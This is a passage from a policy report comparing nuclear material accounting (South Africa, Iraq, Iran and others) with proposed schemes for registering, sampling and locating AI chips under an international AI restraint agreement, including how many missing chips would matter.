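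"Nuclear Verification in South Africa" (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) is the inspectors' own account. The inspection team compared operating records with accounting records from the same years, and needed extensive help from the South African authorities to enter closed plants and read the old files. In 1993, after about two years of work, the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the enrichment plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

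South Africa kept its former nuclear weapons program secret during those two years. On March 24, 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had run a program to build seven gun-type bombs, the simplest design, and had dismantled it before joining the treaty. The inspectors had already suspected this because South Africa was storing a large amount of weapon-grade uranium as metal. The treaty required new members to declare their nuclear material, but not their past weapons work. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

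South Africa had therefore told the truth about its uranium but hidden what it had used the uranium for. After the announcement, the IAEA added weapons experts to its team and extended the investigation to the former bomb program. The government had destroyed many of that program's documents, but the enrichment plant's records, which the uranium account depended on, survived.

### Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons

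After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and destroy them under international supervision. Iraq handed over part of its stock. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest, keeping few records, and it admitted the destruction only in 1992. From then on, inspectors had to estimate what might be left by taking what Iraq had made or imported and subtracting what it had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s and what it could show it had destroyed. Iraq supplied most of the numbers, and many were incomplete or false.

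In 1995 this method uncovered Iraq's secret biological weapons program. Inspectors learned that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, a nutrient for culturing bacteria, than its hospitals could use, and could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. They inferred that Iraq had made biological weapons, and Iraq admitted it that July. Afterwards, anyone who looked at Iraq's accounts had good reason to think that an unexplained gap meant a hidden program.

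The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel of experts concluded the following year that most of Iraq's banned weapons programs were gone but that important issues remained. The nuclear accounts were in better order. The IAEA had removed all the known weapon-usable material and saw no sign that meaningful amounts remained, though it warned that it could not be completely certain.

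Inspections resumed in November 2002 under a new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. In January 2003 Blix described an Iraqi air force document that listed 13,000 chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, whereas Iraq had declared using 19,500. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Nobody had seen these bombs, and the discrepancy came from comparing two sets of Iraqi papers about a war that had ended 15 years earlier. In a February speech to the Security Council, published by UNMOVIC, Blix said that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he did not rule it out.

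The American and British governments were much less careful. A British dossier of September 2002 listed up to 360 tonnes of bulk chemical agent that inspectors had been unable to account for. It asserted that Iraq had usable weapons from both old stocks and recent production. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had possessed enough material to make over 25,000 liters of anthrax and had given no evidence of destroying it. On March 18 Prime Minister Tony Blair read Parliament a similar list and called it "palpably absurd" to claim that Saddam Hussein had decided in recent years to destroy the weapons unilaterally.

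Both governments also relied on intelligence about new production, much of which proved wrong, but the lists gave their case precise quantities and the authority of the UN. The lists were easier to misread because the Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, so failing to account for a weapon broke Iraq's obligations whether or not the weapon still existed. Bush and Blair were right that Iraq had not met that burden, but they wrongly treated the amounts it could not document as amounts it still had.

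UNMOVIC was still trying to close the gaps. Its *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a 173-page document dated March 6, set out the open questions. The next day Blix told the Security Council that Iraq, with its well-developed bureaucracy, should have been able to produce more documents, according to a UN transcript. Iraq had begun to dig up a site where it said it had destroyed bombs in 1991, and had found eight complete bombs as well as fragments. Blix estimated that the main remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", as quoted in Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain*.

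The inspectors did not get those months, because they withdrew on March 18 and the invasion began soon after. According to a UN summary of his final briefing, Blix said the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programs, and no significant quantities of banned items apart from Al Samoud 2 missiles. They had seen 50 of those missiles destroyed.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and questioned its scientists. In 2004 it concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them. It also judged that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The claim Blair had called absurd was therefore close to the truth, except that the destruction had happened more than a decade earlier. Some of the missing items still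 existed. Over the following years American troops found roughly 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs, many of them corroded. All dated from before 1991 and were left over from the old program, after the government had lost track of them or abandoned them.

The Iraq Survey Group found reasons other than hidden weapons for Iraq's failure to clear itself sooner, which had looked like guilt. Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still have banned weapons. Some officials also had private reasons. Scientists from the biological program told the investigators that they had poured anthrax onto the ground near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened of him to tell the UN.

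### Iran's uranium since June 2025

When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. This uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and could be made weapon-grade with a short period of further enrichment. The agency has not been able to check the stockpile since. In a report of September 1, 2026, the agency said it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

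Inspectors have only a book figure for this uranium from the day the bombing began and no physical inventory to compare it with, so none of it is strictly "material unaccounted for". The uranium may be buried under collapsed tunnels, or Iran may have moved some or all of it. If it is still where it was, inspectors could in principle find the containers, measure them and account for most of it.

A newer completeness problem involves another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025, the day before the attacks started. No inspector has ever visited it. In its report of November 13, 2026, the IAEA expresses increasing concern about the plant, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel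 network that was among the targets. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

Iran says it is refusing because of the danger of attack. It told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under military threat, but that it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, as reported in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Iran's explanation is plausible, but a state that was secretly enriching the uranium further could give the same one. Inspectors who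 verified the uranium would also learn where it is, and two of the states that bombed Iran would like to know its location.

### What it takes to explain a gap

Inspectors explained a gap most easily when they could combine old records with physical evidence and go wherever the two led them. The six cases differ a good deal in how much of this they had:

| Case | Records | Access | Physical evidence | Result |
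|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai | Long accounts, but poor figures for waste | Full | Waste samples, neutron readings | 147 of 206 kg traced |
| THORP | Good, but staff disbelieved them | Full | Liquid on the cell floor | Leak found |
| North Korea | Declaration contradicted by samples | Refused at two suspected waste sites | Plutonium and waste samples | Declaration false, amount unknown |
| South Africa | Old operating records survived | Full, including closed plants | The declared uranium itself | Declaration supported |
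| Iraq | Few for the destruction of 1991 | Broad from late 2002 | Bomb fragments, little trace of bulk agent | Mostly explained after the invasion |
| Iran | Estimate from June 2025 | Refused at bombed sites | None on the stockpile since the strikes | Open |

By early 2003 inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq, but access alone was not enough because much of what they needed to find no longer existed. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that soil tests could show how much agent Iraq had poured into the ground years earlier, so UNMOVIC still needed documents and witnesses. South Africa's enrichment plant had shut down by the time inspectors arrived, but its staff had recorded what they did while it was running, when they had no inspectors to convince.

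Physical evidence was most useful when a state's records were unreliable, because it is harder to falsify. North Korea could not change how much americium had built up in its plutonium, whatever it wrote in its declaration. But one set of samples can prove that a declaration is false without showing how much material is missing. To work out the amount, inspectors needed the access that North Korea refused.

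A state's cooperation with inspectors is a less reliable sign of honesty than it seems. North Korea obstructed inspectors and was hiding plutonium. Iraq obstructed them for years and, by 2003, had no stockpile to hide. South Africa opened its plants and archives but kept quiet about its bombs for more than a year. If a state refuses to cooperate, inspectors can't settle whether it is hiding material, but they can't conclude from the refusal alone that it is.

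Nothing comparable to americium would show when someone had used a chip or for how long, so inspectors would depend more on records made at the time and on having watched owners scrap or move their chips. Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 without such records or inspectors watching, and 12 years later it could not prove that they were gone.

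## Counting chips by serial number

An AI chip can carry a unique serial number, so an inspector can ask its owner to produce that particular chip, which is impossible with a particular gram of plutonium. A register of serial numbers with a declared location for each chip, if kept from the start, would also give inspectors the kind of record they lacked in Iraq.

### Chips beside nuclear material

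Chips and nuclear material differ in most of the properties that matter to an inspector:

| Property | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Often powder, liquid or gas | Separate objects that can carry unique numbers |
| Usual innocent cause of a gap | Measurement error, hold-up | Faulty records, unreported scrapping |
| Traces | Radiation, and particles that linger for years | None that set them apart from other electronics |
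| Trade | Small and licensed | Large and commercial, with rental and resale |
| Useful life | Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years | A few years |

Chips can be counted with almost no measurement error, so the IAEA's rule for items would apply, and the gap between the register and the count should be zero. It is harder to confirm that each object is the one listed in the register. An inspector in a data center sees servers, which usually hold several chips each, and anyone can copy a server's label. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that an inspector examined substitute equipment. A serial number read from the chip through software is harder to fake, especially if the chip must also authenticate itself with a secret cryptographic key.

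Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of uranium handled there years earlier. AI chips leave no such traces, even in a room that held them last month. Inspectors might notice heavy cables and strong cooling, but ordinary data centers have those too.

Chips also wear out, and owners retire working ones when newer models do the same job with less electricity. Owners can legitimately remove these chips from their inventory, so they could also divert a working chip by falsely reporting it as broken or scrapped. Plutonium decays at a known rate, so inspectors can check an operator's reported decay losses with a calculation. They can't do the same when a data center reports unusually many breakdowns.

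According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to track sensitive chips by having employees watch the production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and it is hard to do for millions of chips.

### The objection that AI is not like uranium

Some critics think the nuclear comparison is misleading. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, points out that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, whereas the most important political use of fission is the bomb. It also argues that AI needs no input that governments can withhold the way they withhold plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them to China on a large scale, Chinese companies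 may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The commentary adds that a state's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, while AI becomes more useful gradually. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes a similar view of governments' ability to keep chips scarce, and adds that the gray market in chips is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

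Much of this is right, but most of it concerns a policy of denying a scarce material to outsiders. The commentary calls the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel". Chip accounting borrows only the IAEA's bookkeeping, and banks and warehouses keep similar accounts for things with many uses. The United States and China would also both be parties to a restraint agreement, so the accounts would not depend on keeping chips from China.

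In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools, one at a time, with possible AI versions. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". The counterpart of a nuclear plant's itemized stock list is a confidential "hardware inventory report", in which a data center would list its chips, processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand it.

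The objection is stronger as a warning that a register might not stay useful for long. If China builds its own advanced factories, inspectors will have more factories to watch, but they could manage this if China has signed the agreement. If developers learn to train dangerous models on a few ordinary chips, however, even a perfect register of AI chips would miss the chips they use. It is also harder to decide how many missing chips are too many than to set a limit for missing nuclear material, because computing power becomes more useful gradually, with no threshold like the amount of material needed for a first bomb.

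### Baker's chip accounts

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for how an international body could check the number, location and condition of all cutting-edge AI chips. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, does not recommend the plan but uses it to show that methods much like those of nuclear inspectors could work.

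Accounting would begin at the factory. States would report each chip's unique identifier, technical specifications and location, as well as the machines that make chips. Inspectors would check the factory's reported output by putting instruments on its production machines and tracking its purchases of materials. They would monitor what passes through the gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile plants after the 1987 INF Treaty. They would also search for undeclared machines and compare the building with its plans to find any hidden rooms.

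After a chip left the factory, the agreement would allow it only in a declared data center, storage site or destruction facility, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip in an undeclared warehouse would therefore violate the agreement, and inspectors would not have to work out why it was there.

To test whether chips have left their declared locations, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the register and ask the operator to show them those chips. An operator who had sold some of them might claim to have shipped them to another site the day before. Baker would close this loophole by requiring each site to keep a chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. Cameras would record the site between visits.

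Inspectors would also look for undeclared chips. At a known data center, they would count the chips in the server rooms, read the serial numbers on some of them, and check rooms that supposedly hold none. Other inspectors at the exits would stop anyone from removing chips before the search reached them. Satellite images could show new construction.

Nuclear history suggests that undeclared sites are a greater danger than declared ones. Baker found no known case in which a state diverted a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards, but the older form of those safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. States may have avoided diverting declared material because inspectors were counting it. If so, the accounting worked, but it also gives a state planning to cheat good reason to build up an undeclared stock instead.

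Chips in transit would travel under camera surveillance in guarded vehicles with GPS devices, and a random check at the destination could reveal a recent theft. American officials have already hidden location trackers in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

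At the end of a chip's life, inspectors would confirm that the owner had destroyed it. Alternatively, the owner could keep retired chips in monitored storage until they were obsolete, which would make a false report of destruction pointless. Baker also wants inspectors to examine randomly chosen chips for tampering and to have broad rights to interview staff and collect tips.

By Baker's count, this gives at least five layers of defense against a large stock of chips at undeclared locations. Some of them appear able to provide a 90 percent chance of detection on their own. A chip at an undeclared location was either made in secret or moved from a declared one, so inspectors who can rule out both can also rule out a hidden stock. But this works only for chips that inspectors have followed since the factory. Older chips would enter the register through each state's first declaration, which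 could omit some of them.

The layers are also not fully independent, because several rely on the same register. An official who could delete 5,000 entries from it would defeat the random checks at every site. Baker acknowledges that the plan would also do little to identify who is responsible for a violation. Records would tie a missing chip to a building or vehicle, its owner and the host state, but inspectors would still have to find out whether the government or a thief took it.

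### How many chips to check

Inspectors could not examine every chip on every visit, so they would need to know how many to check. Suppose a register lists N chips, r of them are missing, and inspectors choose n at random. Any one missing chip has a probability of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The probability that all r of them stay out is roughly (1 − n/N)^r. If β is the risk that inspectors are willing to take of finding nothing, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

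n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))

Take a register of 100,000 chips with 1,000 missing, and let β be 5 percent. The thousandth root of 0.05 is about 0.997, so inspectors need to check about 0.3 percent of the register, or 300 chips, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one absence. The number rises steeply as the loss gets smaller:

| Missing from 100,000 chips | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
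|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 26,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Sampling therefore takes few checks to detect a large diversion but is a poor way to detect a small one. Inspectors who wanted to detect ten missing chips might as well count every chip. For a rough estimate, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. The owners of 100,000 chips would then lose less than 0.1 percent of a year's computing to 300 checks, and about 7 percent to 26,000 checks. Inspectors could reduce the loss by examining neighboring chips together.

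Finding the same number of missing chips takes more checks in a larger register. If 1,000 chips were missing from a register of a million, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks instead of 300. This is a problem for a restraint agreement, because the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, and the same number becomes harder to detect as the world's stock grows.

Baker uses a slightly different formula, log(1 − p)/log(1 − M/N), where p is the desired chance of detection and M is the number of chips in a serious violation. This formula allows the same chip to be drawn twice, so it gives a somewhat higher number of checks when the sample is large, about 30,000 for ten missing chips. Baker applied it to a deliberately enormous world stock of 2.5 billion chips. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors would need to examine about 58,000 chips a year if 100,000 were missing,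 or 580,000 if only 10,000 were missing. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines around 140,000 items a year in its physical inventories, so even the larger figure is only about four times what nuclear inspectors already do.

Checking a random sample of chips can miss a real loss, but it can't create a false one, as a badly calibrated instrument can. Inspectors therefore don't have to balance missed losses against statistical false alarms. If a chip isn't where the list says it should be, the discrepancy is real, though the cause may only be an error in the list.

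Inspectors can't tell from one missing chip how many are missing in total. If they check 300 chips and can't find three of them, their best estimate is that 1 percent of the chips on the register, or 1,000, are missing. But the true number could easily be as low as 200 or as high as 2,900. They would have to check many more chips to get a useful estimate.

The formula also assumes that inspectors sample at random from the whole register. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 100 data centers, and one center has secretly sold all of its 1,000 chips. To save on travel, inspectors visit ten randomly chosen centers and check 30 chips at each. They still make 300 checks, but their chance of discovering the loss is only 10 percent, because they can discover it only if they visit the center that sold its chips. A random sample of 300 chips from the whole register would send them to about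 95 of the 100 centers. Baker also recommends visits at random times and short notice, so that operators have no time to borrow chips from elsewhere.

### Tracking chips or hunting for data centers

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue against relying on finding large data centers instead of tracking every chip. The alternative is appealing because large data centers are conspicuous, and a state that found them all would not need a register to know where the chips were. Scher later worked on the draft treaty with the limit of 16 H100s.

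Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking an agreement would divide its training run among many small sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30 percent, a government could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers around the world already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so one such site could sit inside an existing building. A military reactor could also supply the power, and air-cooled chips would not need unusual plumbing. The sites would become easier to hide as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in computing per watt, and at that rate a site with the same computing power would need only about 0.6 megawatts after five years.

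A list of all large data centers would also cover too much, since more than 80 percent of the power data centers used when Scher and Thiergart wrote went to work other than AI. Some data centers house classified government networks, and no state wants foreign inspectors in those buildings. The inspectors would only be looking for AI chips, so it would be simpler to track the chips from the few factories that make them.

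The argument about small sites is convincing, and it also limits chip accounting. If inspectors can't find a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips by its power use, they can't rely on power use to find 5,000 registered chips that have gone missing. The register would show that chips were missing, and perhaps which site had them last, but finding them would depend on documents, witnesses and intelligence. Scher and Thiergart would use both methods and give more weight to counting chips. Their approach also depends on preventing smuggling, since every chip that leaves the supply chain unrecorded has to be found in the way they consider least reliable.

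### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Visits are slow and expensive, so several groups have proposed that chips report their own location. The most popular method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

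In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) prefers this method to GPS because it is harder to fake. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make the answer arrive sooner. The method is much less precise than GPS, though IAPS considers it precise enough to enforce export controls, especially when combined with a central register of chips. IAPS also expected that a version needing only new software would be fairly cheap.

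The secret key is the main weakness. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted it could answer from anywhere on the chip's behalf. A computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in a secret data center in another country.

The method also works only when a chip is running and connected. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that it gives little information while chips are being shipped or stored in warehouses. A chip that doesn't answer may be in a crate, broken, or running in a building with no outside connection. Avellar suggests using the delay check as a first filter, then following up with a visit or a live video tour when something looks odd. A video tour is cheaper, but an operator could stage it or generate the footage with AI.

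*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the alternatives and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that delay checks backed by physical inspections are the most feasible combination and better than video tours or inventory software. Such a system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more costly. But CSET thinks the system's shortcomings are significant and that policymakers have given them too little attention. It recommends that one organization keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent party run the servers.

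The lack of precision would be a bigger problem for a restraint agreement than it is for export controls. Export officials mainly want to know which country a chip is in, but a government cheating on an agreement would probably move chips from a declared building to an undeclared one on its own territory. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so an extra 50 km adds only half a millisecond to the round trip, which ordinary network delays could hide. Inspectors could put a landmark server inside the declared building, but with that much access they could also count the chips.

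A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a processor in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article concludes that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. The Singapore example is a good argument against treating location as proof of lawful use, but it doesn't show that tracking is infeasible, and Nvidia has reportedly said in private that it could be done.

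### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some of these checks for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House version followed the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to *Chip Security Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment of a Super Micro co-founder the week before the vote had added urgency.

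The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism has to help officials verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but it need not be part of the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) included options such as periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks by signal delay. The bill's supporters at the Center for AI Safety stress in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

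Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. A company that can predict the date can prepare for the visit. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the criticism is statistically correct, because random sampling loses its value when the operator has time to fill gaps in the inventory. The Commerce Department could still require surprise visits in its own rules.

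In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

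On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. On December 4, the final text was still not public.

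Even then, the Act would not create the accounts that a restraint agreement needs. It covers chips abroad but not those in American data centers, and the information would go to the US government, so China would learn nothing from it about American stocks. Its value for an agreement would be practical experience. Avellar makes this case for export checks in general, which could test methods that states might later use to monitor one another.

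### Nvidia's own tracking

Nvidia has begun to track some of its chips, though no law yet requires it to. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips so far, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also continues to visit customers' sites to check that chips are still where they are allowed to be.

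Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal reports. Fleet Intelligence alone would not find those computers, because a smuggler has no reason to connect them to it. But Nvidia could compare its sales records with the chips that are connected and list the rest for auditors to look for. Some of the listed chips would be in storage or broken, and others might belong to customers who have no obligation to use the tool.

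## How many missing chips would matter

Any register of millions of chips will list some that nobody can find, so the parties to a restraint agreement would have to decide how large a gap should worry them. Nuclear inspectors judge gaps against a threshold called the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Chips have no official equivalent. The parties could derive one from the size of a forbidden training run, but the result would depend on debatable assumptions and would fall every year as algorithms improve.

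### Chips, servers or H100-equivalents

The same loss can look large or small depending on the unit used to count it. Suppose an operator can't account for 21 machines. Ten are servers with eight Nvidia A100s each, and another ten are servers with eight of the next-generation H100s each. The last is a GB200 NVL72, a full rack with 72 newer chips.

| Missing machines | Servers | Chips | H100-equivalents |
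|---|---|---|---|
| A100 servers | 10 | 80 | 25 |
| H100 servers | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 1 | 72 | 182 |
| Total | 21 | 232 | 287 |

The rack makes up less than 5 percent of the missing servers but 63 percent of the missing computing power. If operators had to report only how many chips they had, an operator could sell the rack, buy 72 secondhand A100s and show inspectors an unchanged total. The word "chip" also needs a definition, because each of the rack's 72 processors consists of two pieces of silicon in one package.

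Inspectors would therefore need to search for missing chips individually, because each has its own serial number, but judge the danger in H100-equivalents. Nuclear inspectors similarly count fuel assemblies and convert them to kilograms of plutonium.

The conversion can be ambiguous. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or as a score of 15,824, which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits. An H100 has about the same score with 8-bit numbers, because it handles half as many bits twice as fast. But Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, writes that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Their 8-bit score would then be 2.2 times their 16-bit score, so two honest inspectors could differ by about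 a factor of two on the same building if one used the 8-bit score and the other the 16-bit score.

Measuring chips by computing speed also leaves out memory, which limits how large a model a cluster can hold. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore caps an unmonitored cluster at both the combined speed and the combined memory (1,280 gigabytes) of 16 H100s. Ten H200s calculate no faster than ten H100s, so they would stay under the speed cap, but at 141 gigabytes each they would exceed the memory cap.

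### A figure for training

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's law on frontier AI starts to apply. An H100 never reaches its rated speed for long, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. If it delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rating, the calculation is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

100 days = 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds

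2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 29,000 chips

This figure is an illustration that no government or treaty draft has adopted, but its scale is realistic, since Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained one of its Opus 4 models with the computing power of about 25,000 H100s.

The length of the run makes the most difference, and efficiency matters less. A state would need 96,000 chips to finish in 30 days, 7,900 to finish in a year, or 4,000 to finish in two. The 100-day run, which takes 29,000 chips, would take 39,000 at 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 14,500 if the developer doubled the original speed by using 8-bit numbers. If a significant quantity is the amount from which a violation *cannot be ruled out*, as it is for bombs, 7,900 is a better choice than 29,000, because a cheating government might be willing to wait a year.

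All these figures are based on a training run that takes 69 million H100-hours. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record the chip-hours each job used. Because the run needs a set amount of chip time, the date of a loss matters as well as its size. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would update their registers every 90 days. A state would need about 32,000 stolen chips to finish the run between two updates. With 7,900, it would still have nine months of training left when the first update was due.

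Small losses also add up, so a chip register would need a running total like the one nuclear inspectors keep. Each missing chip would stay on the list until someone found it or proved it was destroyed. Otherwise, a state could lose 2,000 chips a year for four years and have more than the 7,900 needed for the year-long run, even though no single year's gap came close to that number.

### Why the figure falls

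A run of 10²⁶ operations may already be too large a benchmark, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that some of these models set new records, and McCandlish warned that a 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models. At the 10²⁵ operations that Anthropic now recommends to regulators, the number of chips needed falls to 2,900 for a 100-day run and 790 for a one-year run.

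On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Nesov was less alarmed, because Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models and the strongest may have taken more computing power. He guesses that a training run the company has put off until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, enough to keep 430,000 H100s busy for 100 days.

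A state trying to match the world's best model needs more chips each year, because the leaders' training runs keep growing, but the number needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. A restraint agreement would hold the leaders roughly where they are, so what matters to inspectors is the number of chips needed to reach a fixed level.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast it falls. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, C, and assumed that

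C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability rises with computing power, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k by comparing larger and smaller models built with the same recipe, and got 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

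If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the number of missing chips that would matter falls from 29,000 to about 5,000 within a year. Plutonium has no comparable trend, since 8 kg is as useful to a bomb maker now as it was in 1977. The chip figure would fall eightfold in 14 months, which is the reduction Cochran's group wanted for plutonium.

The estimate is very uncertain. It rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, which separately gave results from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the best algorithms, their central figure was ninefold. Older estimates are lower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the operations needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which is a factor of 1.7 a year. Scher and colleagues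 use a factor of three. Starting from 29,000 chips, these rates diverge quickly:

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 17,000 | 10,000 | 6,100 |
| 3-fold | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 6-fold | 4,800 | 800 | 130 |
| 9-fold | 3,200 | 360 | 40 |

The smallest numbers in the table are the least reliable. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique barely helps a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test for this. If the effect is strong, improvements that cut the chips needed for a run from 29,000 to 5,000 may do much less to cut them from 800 to 130.

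Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery would reduce the number of chips needed from 29,000 to 4,000 at once, and a secret program might make that discovery without telling anyone.

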